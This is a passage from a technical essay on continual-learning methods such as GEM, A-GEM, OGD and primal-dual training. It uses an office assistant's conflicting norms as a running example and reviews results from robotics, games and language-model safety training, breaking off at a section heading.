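In linear regression, the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters is the input, so stored directions stay accurate as the parameters change. The same is true of the infinitely wide networks that Bennani and colleagues studied. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) analyses OGD for linear regression, but a language model is not linear in its parameters.

To recompute its gradients for fifty earlier norms with 300 stored cases each, GEM has to run 15,000 cases through the network at every step, 500 times as many as in a batch of thirty new cases. A-GEM gets a fresh gradient from a single random batch of stored cases. Refreshing OGD's gradients after each task halved its forgetting on rotated digits, but the operator has to keep cases that could otherwise be deleted.

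GEM also compares each step only with the one before, so it never reverses the small rises in L_A that still occur. The operator can detect them by recording L_A when training on norm C begins and measuring it again every few hundred steps. This takes far less compute than calculating gradients at every step, and unlike the angle test, it measures the accumulated change.

### What the optimiser does to a projected step

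The guarantees for GEM and OGD assume that the network moves exactly along g̃. Plain gradient descent does this, but Adam does not. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and another of their squares, v. Apart from a tiny constant and a correction for the first few steps, it then moves the parameter by −ηm/√v. Adam therefore moves parameters with large recent gradients much less than their gradients alone would imply.

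Suppose g_A = (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1). Their inner product is zero, so a plain step leaves the loss on A unchanged. If Adam scales the first parameter's step by 0.1 and the second's by 1, the step becomes (0.1, −1). Its inner product with g_A is −0.9, and the loss on A rises by 0.9η.

Projecting Adam's output instead, as Saha and Roy did, protects the old task but can remove the guarantee that the new loss falls. Suppose the gradient for norm C is (2, 1) and Adam scales it to (0.2, 1). Removing the component along g_A gives (−0.4, 0.4). This step leaves the loss on A unchanged but raises the loss on C by 0.4η.

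A correction that takes the scaling into account avoids both problems. It subtracts a multiple of the rescaled old gradient, (0.1, 1), chosen to make the result perpendicular to g_A. The step is then about (0.09, −0.09), which leaves A unchanged and lowers the loss on C by 0.09η. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that measures angles using Fisher information, which reflects how strongly a change in the parameters alters the network's output probabilities. The paper reports strong results on digits and small photographs.

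Adam can also cancel a projection that removes only part of the gradient. Suppose the gradient for a protected parameter is steadily 2, and the method halves it to 1. Without the method, Adam divides 2 by the square root of 4 and takes a step of η. With it, Adam divides 1 by the square root of 1 and takes the same step, so the protection is lost. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 256-million-parameter language model in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*. When they halved the gradient along old directions, Adam's effective learning rate there rose 2.14-fold, close to the predicted factor of two.

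To fix this, they use the projected gradient for m and the original gradient for v. In the example, Adam then divides 1 by 2, so the step stays halved. They trained the model on eight kinds of text in turn, once in an ordinary sequence and once in a sequence where successive tasks overlapped heavily. Lower scores mean less forgetting.

| Forgetting | Ordinary sequence | High overlap |
|---|---|---|
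| No protection | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| Projected gradient in both m and v | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Garg and colleagues' method | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Replay of 0.5% of the old data | 9.8 | 11.6 |
| Projected gradient in m only, fixed strength | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Projected gradient in m only, adaptive strength | 9.1 | 9.4 |

On the ordinary sequence, the change to Adam mattered more than adding the projection. Hu and colleagues also tested keeping the projected gradient in both averages while rescaling v until the step sizes matched, and forgetting fell from 11.0 to 9.4. This is good evidence that the inflated steps caused most of the difference, but not all of it, because keeping the two gradients separate also reduced forgetting by 0.9 under an optimiser that has no v.

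The results with high overlap are harder to interpret. The fixed-strength version forgot more than the unprotected model. The adaptive version produced the best average by weakening the projection as more of the new gradient fell within the protected directions. But an operator who wants to keep confidences safe might not want protection that weakens as the conflict grows. Keeping confidences and answering managers probably overlap a good deal, since both concern the same employees and much the same questions.

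### How well the memory represents a norm

Even an exact constraint protects only the stored cases. A-GEM's constraint is weaker because each step uses only a random batch of them.

A step affects some cases more than others. Suppose a step makes the assistant less discreet on average, and the average harm is a tenth of the standard deviation across cases. A random batch of ten cases will miss the harm about 38% of the time, and a batch of 128 about 13% of the time. With 1,300 cases, the chance of missing it is below one in a thousand. These odds are tolerable if the same harmful direction recurs, because A-GEM draws a new batch at each step and will detect the harm on most steps.

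Gaps in the memory are worse than noise from sampling batches, because they are the same at every step. GEM avoids this noise by using the whole memory, but if the operator stored no case about medical information, recomputing the gradients will not reveal that the assistant has started to disclose it.

When each case has its own constraint, choosing which cases to store amounts to choosing the constraints. Suppose the operator has room for two cases about confidences, and can choose among these three:

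| Case | Gradient | Change in loss after a step along (0, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A job search | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Another job search | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | −0.3η |
| A medical condition | (0, 0, −1) | +1η |

If she stores both job searches, the step (0, 3, 1) satisfies both constraints but makes the assistant less careful with medical information, because the second job search constrains the step almost no further than the first. If she stores one job search and the medical case, the closest permitted step to g is (0, 3, 0), which harms none of the three cases.

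This favours storing cases whose gradients point in different directions over storing a typical sample. But mislabelled cases and extremely rare situations also have unusual gradients. A program that selects for variety would tend to fill the memory with them, so someone has to review its selections. Gradients also change as the network learns, and two cases whose gradients point the same way now may not after another thousand steps.

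Orthogonal projection methods face the same problem when they summarise a whole task by a few directions. *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning* (2023) attributes this to pooling samples from all of a task's classes, which can make the protected directions too biased to represent the task. It therefore builds a separate set of directions for each class.

### When nobody announces a new norm

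GEM starts a new store of examples when each task begins, so it needs a signal that marks the start of a task. A-GEM and OGD need the same signal to time when they add examples or gradients to memory. New office norms, however, are rarely announced. For example, managers may start asking the assistant about contractors as well as employees, and over some months people come to expect different answers about the two.

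Farajtabar and colleagues argue that OGD suits gradual changes of this kind because it doesn't need to distinguish tasks. That is true of the projection, which treats all stored directions alike, but their algorithm still stores new directions at the end of each task. Lamers, Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering-based Domain-Incremental Learning*, removed this dependence on task boundaries from versions of both A-GEM and OGD by updating the memory after every batch.

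Both versions start a fixed number of clusters from randomly drawn items and assign each new item to the cluster with the nearest centre. When a cluster is full, the algorithm discards its less informative members and moves its centre to the average of the rest. The memory therefore stays the same size however many tasks arrive. Lamers and colleagues report that both versions reduce forgetting even though the network receives no task labels in training or testing.

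Continuous updating has a drawback for A-GEM, because the memory soon contains examples of the norm the assistant is currently learning. If the gradient for norm C is (−2, 1, 1), its inner product with the average of g_A and g_B is −0.5, so ordinary A-GEM corrects the step. But if a third of the memory consists of cases about norm C, the average gradient becomes (−1, 2, 1)/3, and the inner product is about +1.7. A-GEM then leaves the step unchanged and the loss on A rises by 2η, because progress on C offsets the damage to A in the average.

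OGD can store gradients for cases the assistant hasn't learned yet, and later steps then avoid changing those outputs even if they are wrong. A small memory limits how much this can block, but also how much of the earlier norms OGD can protect. A rare norm is especially at risk in either version, because its few cases may fall in a cluster dominated by other cases, and the algorithm may then discard them.

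### Robots and games

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards. Its training data depends on its own behaviour, so the data is less stable than a fixed set of labelled images. An assistant that learns from how people respond to it would be in a similar position.

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, tested A-GEM on a simulated robot arm. The arm learned ten tasks in turn, such as hammering a nail and closing a tap, and then went through the same ten again. It had a million time steps for each. These are averages over twenty runs, where forgetting is the drop in success rate since the end of training on a task:

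| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Replay from all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 |

PackNet reserves a share of the parameters for each task and then freezes them. A-GEM was barely better than no protection, although it took 47% more computing time. To find out why, Wołczyk and colleagues ran tests on only the first ten tasks. They stored 100,000 samples per task, ten times the number they give for A-GEM in their methods description. They varied the batch size from 128 to 512 for new samples and from 128 to 1,024 for stored ones, but no setting was significantly better than the rest.

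One of their conjectures is that methods do worse when they constrain the critic, the network that estimates how much reward the robot's actions will bring. EWC and PackNet protected only the actor, the network that chooses those actions, and left the critic free to adapt to the current task. A-GEM and replay had to constrain both, probably because they need the critic to compute the actor's loss on old tasks. When Wołczyk and colleagues applied EWC to the critic as well, performance fell sharply. The conjecture would also explain why replay did so badly even with every past sample available. Replay's forgetting score was low because it learned little in the first place.

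They also suspect that gradients in reinforcement learning vary too much for the first-order test to work. Larger batches should have reduced that problem and didn't, though 1,024 samples may still have been too few.

Adam is another possible cause, since Wołczyk and colleagues trained with it and do not mention changing it to preserve A-GEM's projection. Saha and Roy's Atari results make this more plausible. Their agent learned six games in turn, with ten million steps for each. When they projected Adam's output instead of its input, the agent largely retained the earlier games under both GPM and their scaled version of it. The scaled version collected 12% more reward than GPM overall, mainly because it learned the later games better. But GPM works quite differently from A-GEM, so its success doesn't show that fixing the optimiser would have made A-GEM work.

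In a smaller study, GEM and A-GEM did better. Bagus and Gepperth (2022), in *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning*, trained a simulated robot to follow a line using a camera, first on a straight track, then on a track with left-hand bends, and finally on a slalom. They signalled each track change to the methods and made sure no track required the robot to unlearn anything. The standard baseline, experience replay, trains on random samples from a large buffer of recent and older experience.

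| Score | Straight | Left-hand bends | Slalom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | −57 | −257 | −55 | −369 |
| A-GEM | 431 | −387 | 316 | 360 |
| GEM | 450 | −109 | 274 | 615 |
| Replay of the worst-performing samples | 665 | −353 | 305 | 617 |

Bagus and Gepperth conclude that the continual-learning methods retained more knowledge than experience replay. But GEM and A-GEM were already far ahead on the straight track, and the constraints can't explain that lead because there was no earlier task to protect. Some of the lead may come from the number of updates, since these methods made three per time step and experience replay made one, though on larger batches. The averages also come from as few as three runs. And because the robot took each test right after training on that track, the scores measure how well it learned each track, not whether it could still drive the earlier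 ones at the end.

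## What the constraints do when norms conflict or are revised

In the examples so far, the office assistant could always learn at least part of the new norm. Now suppose the operator asks it to tell managers everything colleagues say. This norm, D, conflicts with keeping confidences and affects nothing else, so its gradient is g = (−2, 0, 0). As before, g_A = (1, 0, 0) and g_B = (0, 1, 0).

GEM's projected gradient is the shortest vector that one can reach by adding non-negative amounts of the old gradients to g. It is therefore zero exactly when

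g = −Σ v_k g_k, with every v_k ≥ 0

Here v_A = 2 and v_B = 0 satisfy the equation, so GEM takes no step and the assistant never learns norm D. For any direction d that satisfies all the constraints, ⟨g, d⟩ = −Σ v_k⟨g_k, d⟩, which can't be positive, so no other correction that satisfies the constraints would lower the loss on D to first order either.

| Method | Direction | Change in loss on A | Change in loss on B | Change in loss on D |
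|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (−2, 0, 0) | +2η | 0 | −4η |
| GEM | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OGD | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A-GEM | (−1, 1, 0) | +1η | −1η | −2η |
| Replay | (−1, 1, 0) | +1η | −1η | −2η |

A-GEM can learn norm D only while the assistant is still improving at crediting others, because that improvement offsets the decline in discretion when the two are averaged. Once g_B has shrunk to zero, g_ref is (0.5, 0, 0) and A-GEM stops learning D as well. Replay continues learning D until the gradients from D and A balance.

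With a memory strength of 0.5 added to each multiplier, GEM would step along (0.5, 0.5, 0). The parameters would keep moving, but the loss on D would rise by η at each step, so movement alone doesn't show that the assistant is learning the new norm.

### Local blockage and true incompatibility

A zero step means only that no small change helps. A solution for both norms may still exist further away. Suppose a network has a single parameter x, with

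L_A = (x² − 1)² and L_C = (x − 1)²

Both losses are zero at x = 1, but L_A is also zero at x = −1, where training on norm A happened to end. The gradient of L_A is zero there, so GEM leaves its first gradient step on norm C unchanged. With η = 0.01, that step moves x to −0.96, where the slope of L_A is about +0.3 and the slope of L_C is −3.92. These slopes have opposite signs, so GEM stops permanently with L_C at 3.84.

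Replay reaches x = 1, where both losses are zero, because the slope of the joint loss is negative everywhere to the left of that point. On the way, L_A rises to 1. In this example, training can reach a network that keeps both norms only by temporarily breaching norm A. A network with millions of parameters probably has a path around such a hump more often, but GEM uses only the gradients at the current parameters and can't search for one.

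Norm D is different because it sometimes requires the reply that norm A forbids. Let p be the probability that the assistant discloses a job search when a manager asks. The loss on A is −ln(1 − p) and the loss on D is −ln p, and no value of p makes both small. Replay with equal weights settles at p = 0.5, so the assistant violates each norm half the time. GEM leaves p unchanged.

The operator can try to tell the two situations apart by training a copy of the assistant on both sets of cases together. If the copy learns both norms well, the blockage was local. If it doesn't, the norms may be incompatible, or the training may just have failed. Reading the cases is a better test, because two cases that require opposite replies to the same situation are incompatible for any network.

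### What the theory of common solutions assumes

*The Ideal Continual Learner* builds its whole analysis on the assumption that a common solution exists. Let G_t be the set of all parameters that minimise the loss on task t. The assumption is that these sets have at least one point in common. The ideal learner then keeps K_t, the set of every solution that is still acceptable after t tasks:

K_t = the parameters in K_{t−1} that have the lowest loss on task t

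Under the assumption, K_t is the overlap of G_1 through G_t, so the learner never forgets anything. The paper calls this learner ideal because nobody can compute these sets for a real network. But a learner that stores only some of the solutions to task 1 may discard the one that would also have solved task 2.

The ideal learner solves the problem GEM started from, except that it limits each old loss to the lowest value attainable rather than the loss the network already had. It finds the same solutions as minimising any positively weighted sum of the losses. So if the norms are compatible and training can find the minimum, the choice of positive weights doesn't matter. An operator arguing about how much weight to give discretion probably faces a real conflict between norms, or a network too limited to satisfy both.

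OGD is a practical version of the ideal learner in one setting, linear regression. There it moves only within K_{t−1} and provably converges to the lowest new loss available in that space. Gradient projection memory does roughly the same layer by layer.

When tasks have no common solution, the ideal learner, OGD and its relatives can all become "obsessed with the past". Suppose one task requires x₁ + x₂ = 1 and the next requires x₁ + x₂ = 3, with squared error as the loss. Both tasks' gradients lie along (1, 1), so OGD removes the entire new gradient. The sum stays at 1 and the new loss stays at 4. If the tasks had come in the other order, the sum would have stayed at 3. Joint training would have reached a sum of 2, with a loss of 1 on each task. OGD keeps whichever requirement came first, which is a poor way to choose between norms.

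A relaxed version lets each old loss exceed its minimum by a margin that shrinks as the number of examples grows. The margin allows for sampling error, but not for a real disagreement about the right reply.

*PMF-CL* (2026) drops the assumption because tasks often conflict, and instead looks for the best trade-off between them, using Pareto optimality as its standard. A set of parameters is Pareto-optimal if no other set lowers one task's loss without raising another's. If the tasks share a minimiser, only one combination of losses is Pareto-optimal. For norms A and D, every value of p is Pareto-optimal, since any change in p lowers one loss and raises the other. An assistant that always tells and one that never tells therefore both meet the standard. Pareto optimality rules out needless harm to a norm but doesn't determine which norm should take priority.

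### Why finding a common solution is hard

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, define a criterion for each task, such as a loss below some tolerance. A learner that never forgets must always have parameters that meet the criteria for all tasks so far. Finding such parameters is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. They conclude that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

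They claim that this holds even for linear models in which each prediction must fall within a fixed distance of its target. That seems wrong, because each stored example contributes two linear inequalities, and linear programming can find a point that satisfies all of them, or establish that there isn't one, in polynomial time. The claim is more plausible for neural networks, whose sets of good parameters can have far more complicated shapes. It is also a claim about the worst case, so it doesn't show that two particular office norms are hard to reconcile.

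Knoblauch and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, a learner that never forgets must be able to reconstruct at least one member of every remaining group of equally good solutions, because the next task may rule out any solution it currently has. They use this to explain why methods that store examples tend to beat penalties such as EWC's, which keep only a rough summary of the past. The comparisons of final accuracy on images mostly fit this explanation, but on the simulated robot arm EWC did far better than replay from all past data.

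### Multipliers as the price of a norm

An operator who can't satisfy every norm fully would like to know what each one costs her. Elenter, Javidi and colleagues (2023), in *Primal Dual Continual Learning*, calculate such a price. They give every earlier task a tolerance, ε_k, the highest average loss anyone will accept on it. In medicine, for example, a regulator's requirements might determine the tolerance. Training then alternates between two updates. The network takes steps to lower

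L_C + Σ λ_k(L_k − ε_k)

and each multiplier λ_k changes according to how far its norm is from its tolerance:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η_d(L_k − ε_k))

where η_d sets the speed of adjustment. This is replay with weights that adjust themselves. If the assistant grows too indiscreet, λ_A rises and the cases about confidences count for more. If L_A is comfortably below its tolerance, λ_A falls towards zero.

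Once training settles, λ_k estimates how much the best achievable loss on the new norm would rise for each unit by which the operator tightened ε_k. The conflict between confidences and reporting to managers gives exact figures:

| Tolerance for L_A | Highest allowed chance of disclosure | Lowest possible L_D | Multiplier λ_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.22 | 20% | 1.61 | 4 |
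| 0.05 | 5% | 3.00 | 19 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, tightening by another 0.01 would raise L_D by at least 0.19.

If the operator demanded a loss of at most 0.05 on both A and D while training on some further norm, no network could meet both limits, and both multipliers would keep growing. Elenter and colleagues saw this happen to a multiplier when they set a tolerance too tight. A multiplier that never levels off is therefore a useful warning of infeasibility, whereas GEM stops both when a norm is blocked and when it has finished learning one, so stopping doesn't reveal which has happened. Elenter and colleagues also show that a solution exists if the sets of best parameters for any two tasks lie within a distance δ of each other, the loss changes by at most M per unit of distance, and each task's tolerance is Mδ above its minimum loss.

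GEM's own multipliers also measure how much each old norm's constraint limits learning of the new norm, but only for a single step. In the original example with norm C, v_A was 2. If the operator allowed the loss on A to rise slightly at that step, the loss on C would fall further, by twice that amount. GEM discards the multipliers after each step, but she could log them. If v_A stayed high for thousands of steps, she could tell that C keeps conflicting with A.

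Elenter and colleagues tested their method on digits, spoken commands, abdominal scans and small photographs. The method had comparatively high accuracy and low forgetting at almost all memory sizes. Its results were modest on the speech task with a small memory, and in some settings no method clearly beat ordinary replay. The multipliers become less reliable when the memory is small or the network is too simple for the tasks.

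They also give more memory to tasks with higher multipliers. This could hurt the harassment norm, whose multiplier may stay near zero for years before the norm matters a great deal. To guard against this, they guarantee each task a minimum share of memory, which in their experiments is half of an equal share. A multiplier also measures only how much keeping a norm limits new learning, so a rule against leaking medical information may have a high multiplier and still be worth keeping.

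### Contradiction, exception, ranking and repeal

People treat a change of policy, an emergency, a question of priority and the end of a rule differently. In GEM, each can produce a new gradient at an obtuse angle to g_A, and GEM always protects the cases as they stand, so the operator has to make a different change for each.

Suppose the company decides that managers must know about job searches. This contradicts the stored cases in which the assistant keeps a job search from a manager, so she has to relabel them to make disclosure the right reply. The constraint from those cases then supports the new policy. Cases in which a colleague asks keep their old labels. If the company hasn't decided, she shouldn't train on the new cases at all, because the resulting policy will depend on which method she uses. GEM and OGD will keep the old policy, while replay will produce a compromise between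 the old and new policies, which the company didn't choose.

An exception leaves the old norm in place. Suppose an employee tells the assistant in confidence that he has disabled the safety guard on a machine, and a colleague who is about to use the machine asks whether it is safe. The assistant should tell her, but whether it can learn to do so depends on whether the input shows the danger. If the input gives no sign of it, the case looks like any other request for a secret, its gradient is (−2, 0, 0), and GEM can't learn it. If the input mentions the disabled guard, the network can respond to that fact separately. The gradient might then be (−2, 0, 1), which GEM corrects to (0, 0, 1). Learning is slower, since the loss falls by η instead of 5η, but the assistant still keeps ordinary confidences.

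So the operator has to change the context the model receives and relabel any old cases that fall under the exception but were overlooked. Malle and colleagues' account of human norms, in which a context activates its own norms, suggests that people would hardly see a conflict here. They would recognise an emergency and apply the norms for emergencies.

Sometimes both norms remain in force, but one should take precedence. If a colleague asks who wrote a confidential report, keeping the confidence might outrank crediting the author. GEM has no way to express this ranking, because it gives all earlier norms absolute priority over the newest one and equal rank among themselves. With Elenter and colleagues' method, the operator could set a tolerance of 0.05 for confidences and 0.22 for credit, so that the network gives up more on credit when it can't satisfy both. But a weight or tolerance applies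 to the average over all of a norm's cases, so it doesn't determine the reply about the confidential report. To determine that reply, the operator also has to apply the ranking when labeling cases where both norms apply.

To repeal a norm, the operator deletes its constraint. This is easy with GEM, which stores each norm's cases separately, and with A-GEM if each pooled case is labeled with its norm. It is harder with OGD, because Gram–Schmidt makes each stored vector depend on the ones before it. In the earlier example, OGD stored the gradient of the case involving both norms, (1, 1, 0), as (0, 1, 0) because it already held (1, 0, 0) for confidences. If the operator deletes (1, 0, 0), the remaining vector no longer fully protects the mixed case, because a step along the first axis now changes the model's output on that case. She would need to have kept the original gradients so that she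 could rebuild the store from them.

Deleting a constraint also doesn't remove the behaviour. The assistant will still keep confidences until later training happens to change that. If the company wants the practice to stop, the operator has to write new cases that show what to do instead.

### Who may change a norm

All these changes are decisions about the norms, and the methods don't specify who makes them. In GEM, anyone who supplies a batch of training data adds a norm, and anyone who can edit the memory can remove one. If the assistant learns from its users, a manager who keeps pressing it for secrets is supplying training data. The employees would want the resulting step to be blocked. A blocked step also gives the operator a reason to find out who is asking for the change and why before she considers relaxing the constraint.

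De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) separate the two roles in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*. Their agent learns from its own view of the world and its own rewards. A separate authority writes logical specifications, which may use features outside the agent's view, and the agent learns to conform to them as far as possible. The company could similarly let managers submit new cases but allow only the operator to relabel or delete old ones.

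Even her authority has limits, because a norm also depends on what the community demands. If a company deletes the cases about keeping confidences, its staff will still expect discretion and will feel betrayed by an assistant that is no longer discreet.

The constraints also preserve a norm that the assistant learned wrongly. Suppose some of the cases about confidences mistakenly show the assistant hiding a harassment report from the investigator who needs it. When someone later adds cases with the right reply, GEM restricts the correction as it would any update that damages norm A.

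Multipliers can help find such mistakes. Elenter and colleagues also gave each stored example its own constraint, and found that both the most informative examples and outliers, such as mislabelled ones, had large multipliers. A person would therefore have to read the examples with the largest multipliers to tell which are mistakes.

### Norms written as rules

A system that stores norms as explicit rules can add an exception by changing one rule, which is much less work than relabelling hundreds of cases. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) defines a normative system with three parts. Regulative norms say what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Constitutive norms say what counts as what, for example that something an employee has posted on the noticeboard isn't a confidence. A priority relation settles conflicts. GEM's memory doesn't store constitutive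 norms or priorities separately, so they exist only as patterns in the labels.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, turn such rules into training signals for a reinforcement-learning agent. A logical formula describes what violates each norm, and a small automaton detects violations as the agent acts. Besides estimating reward as usual, the agent learns to estimate separately how many violations of each norm an action will lead to. It then chooses the action with the best weighted sum of these estimates. The designer supplies only a ranking of the norms, from which an algorithm computes the smallest weights that make the agent minimise violations of the top norm first, then the next, and so on.

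One test of these "ordered normative restraining bolts" used a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore to sell. Its highest-priority norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the next was to avoid dangerous areas. The only route to the market crossed a dangerous area. With only the norm against dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the dangerous area it couldn't avoid and stayed out of another, although the route through that one offered more resources.

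The market norm ranked higher but got the lower computed weight, 15.5 compared with 57.5 for avoiding danger. The profit from selling probably already drew the merchant to the market, so the norm had to add only a little. An operator who tried to rank norms by giving the more important one a bigger weight could easily get the weights wrong.

Exceptions and repeals are simple to handle with this method. In another test, a norm forbade cutting wood, with a penalty of 88.1. After fifteen time steps, a permission came into force to cut wood if the merchant had none, with a reward of 88.1 that cancelled the penalty. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and then cut no more. To suspend a norm, the designer sets its weight to zero and at most has to recompute the other weights, which is the part of the calculation that takes less computation. But each estimate assumes that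 the agent will otherwise behave as it did before the change, so its new behaviour may not be the best possible.

The main drawback is the computation required to find the weights. For the merchant's two norms, this took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, and in the worst case the computation required grows exponentially. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that a strict ranking can also produce absurd results. A self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions will never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. They therefore let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight decline on a higher one, and search for suitable weights by trial and error.

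The experiments used the arcade game Pac-Man. One norm forbade eating ghosts, and a higher-ranking one required the player to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points. Adding a permission to eat blue ghosts made it possible to obey all the norms. The experiments used two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, and each result is an average over twenty trained agents.

| Norms in force | Algorithm | Games without the required ghost | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game |
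|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 64.7% | 3.71 |
| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 |
| Both norms | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 |
| Both norms | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 |
| Both norms and the permission | DQN | 17.3% | 0.21 |
| Both norms and the permission | PPO | 4.8% | 0.40 |

In the first two rows, every ghost counts as forbidden, and in the last two only the orange one does. PPO followed the ranking, eating one ghost and usually no more. DQN, with the same norms and weights, almost always obeyed the lower norm but broke the higher one in about 40% of games. So a written ranking doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn to follow it. The permission relieved much of the conflict, and a second set of weights brought DQN's violations down to 7.8% and 0.05. PPO benefited less, perhaps because its inputs made it hard to tell the ghosts apart, and so to recognise when the permission applied. The researchers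 suspected this difficulty with the inputs when they tested the permission without the eating requirement.

In both of these systems, a person writes the rules. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents infer them from what others do. A rule is either a prohibition or an obligation with a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, cleaners must clean the river within twenty steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Each agent assumes that everyone else knows and follows a shared set of rules. It considers a rule more probable when others act against their own interests in a way the rule would explain, and less probable when they break it. It follows the rules it finds probable enough. In a simulated orchard, agents needed orders of magnitude less experience to learn norms than methods that learn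 from punishment alone, and the norms survived as newcomers replaced experienced agents.

Such an agent can revise a norm very quickly. Suppose it is 95% sure of a rule against telling managers about job searches, and a disclosure is ten times less likely if the rule holds than if it doesn't. After seeing one disclosure, its confidence falls to about 66%, and after two, to 16%. No other rule has to change. But the agent has then largely abandoned the norm of confidentiality because two colleagues broke it. People often break norms that they still expect others to keep, and an agent that learns only from conduct has trouble telling whether a norm has been broken or dropped. Complaints about the disclosures would be better evidence that the norm still stands.

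Rules of this kind need terms that the system can recognise. In the merchant's world, labels mark whether the agent is in a dangerous area and whether the sun has set. An office has no labels to mark a remark as a confidence, or a risk as serious enough to justify breaking one. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that a separate technique, such as object detection for images, could supply the labels, and a language model might do this for conversations. The operator could then repeal a rule in a moment, but to revise what counts as a confidence, she would have to retrain the labelling model without making it worse at the distinctions it already draws.

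## What has been tested on language models

Most experiments so far have trained image classifiers, robots or game-playing agents. In a language model, as in the office example, projection can protect a norm only if the model can learn later material without changing its parameters in the directions that encode the norm.

Researchers have mostly studied whether language models keep earlier norms by looking at safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and this refusal is the closest thing to a norm in their experiments.

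### Low-rank adapters

OGD's storage runs to terabytes for a large language model, because each stored direction is as long as the list of parameters in training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) shortens the list. It freezes a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and training changes only A and B.

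In Llama-2-7B, an open model released by Meta in 2023, a typical matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million entries. With r = 16, A and B together have 131,072 entries, 1/128 as many. Adapters on four matrices in each of the model's 32 layers have 16.8 million entries, so 200 gradients take up only 6.7 gigabytes.

Adapters also make the first-order rule less accurate, because the model multiplies B by A. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the adapter adds ab = 0.5 to a weight. To first order, raising a and lowering b by half as much leaves the product unchanged. But raising a by 1 and lowering b by 0.5 reduces the product to 0. Stored directions can therefore go out of date even where the model's output is linear in W.

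### Protecting general ability from safety training

Safety training often makes a model less useful, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this loss with orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), which is meant to protect the model's general abilities during safety training.

OGPSA uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. Every few steps, it computes the loss gradient on a batch from each set and makes the two gradients perpendicular with Gram–Schmidt. It then removes the safety gradient's components along both. Like OGD, it blocks improvements along these directions as well as damage, but it protects only two directions at a time, in models with seven or eight billion parameters.

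Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 safety examples. The models first learned to imitate good replies, and then to prefer them over bad ones. These are the scores for Qwen after both stages, in per cent, where higher is better:

| Method | Resisting jailbreaks | Refusing toxic requests | Following instructions | Short factual questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
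| Before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Plain safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 73.4 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| LoRA without projection | 100.0 | 69.9 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 64.8 |
| Replay of 10,000 general examples | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

OGPSA preserved nearly all of Qwen's ability to follow instructions, with little loss of safety. Replay weakened the safety training considerably, perhaps because half of its data was unrelated to safety. OGPSA caused a larger loss of safety on Llama, which refused 45.8% of toxic requests, compared with 59.4% after plain training. Llama's score for following instructions was 57.7% with OGPSA and 43.3% with plain training.

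The headline result is less impressive because it depends heavily on one benchmark. Sun and colleagues average the relative change on ten benchmarks, and OGPSA raises this average from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. One of the ten tests short factual questions. The original Qwen answers only 3.3% of them correctly, so a recovery from 0.5% to 3.0% counts as a very large relative gain. This benchmark accounts for about 7.5 points of Qwen's gain in the average. On Llama it accounts for more than the whole gain, and plain training does slightly better on the average of the other nine. The paper does advise readers to look at the individual scores too.

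Gradient projection memory also worked fairly well. After the first stage on Qwen, it scored 61.9% for following instructions, compared with 63.0% for OGPSA and 57.3% for plain training.

The experiments also confirm that stale directions are a problem in language models. Qwen got 3.35% of the factual questions right when it went through only the second kind of training and OGPSA recomputed its directions every five steps. When OGPSA computed them only once, Qwen got 1.50%, no better than the 1.57% it got with no protection.

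It is hard to predict which examples will protect an ability. In the first kind of training, using only the truthful answers gave 3.7% on the factual questions, and using only the helpful ones gave 1.2%. Maths word problems gave 3.4%, although they contain none of the facts tested, perhaps because maths problems and factual questions both have definite answers.

### Protecting safety from new domains

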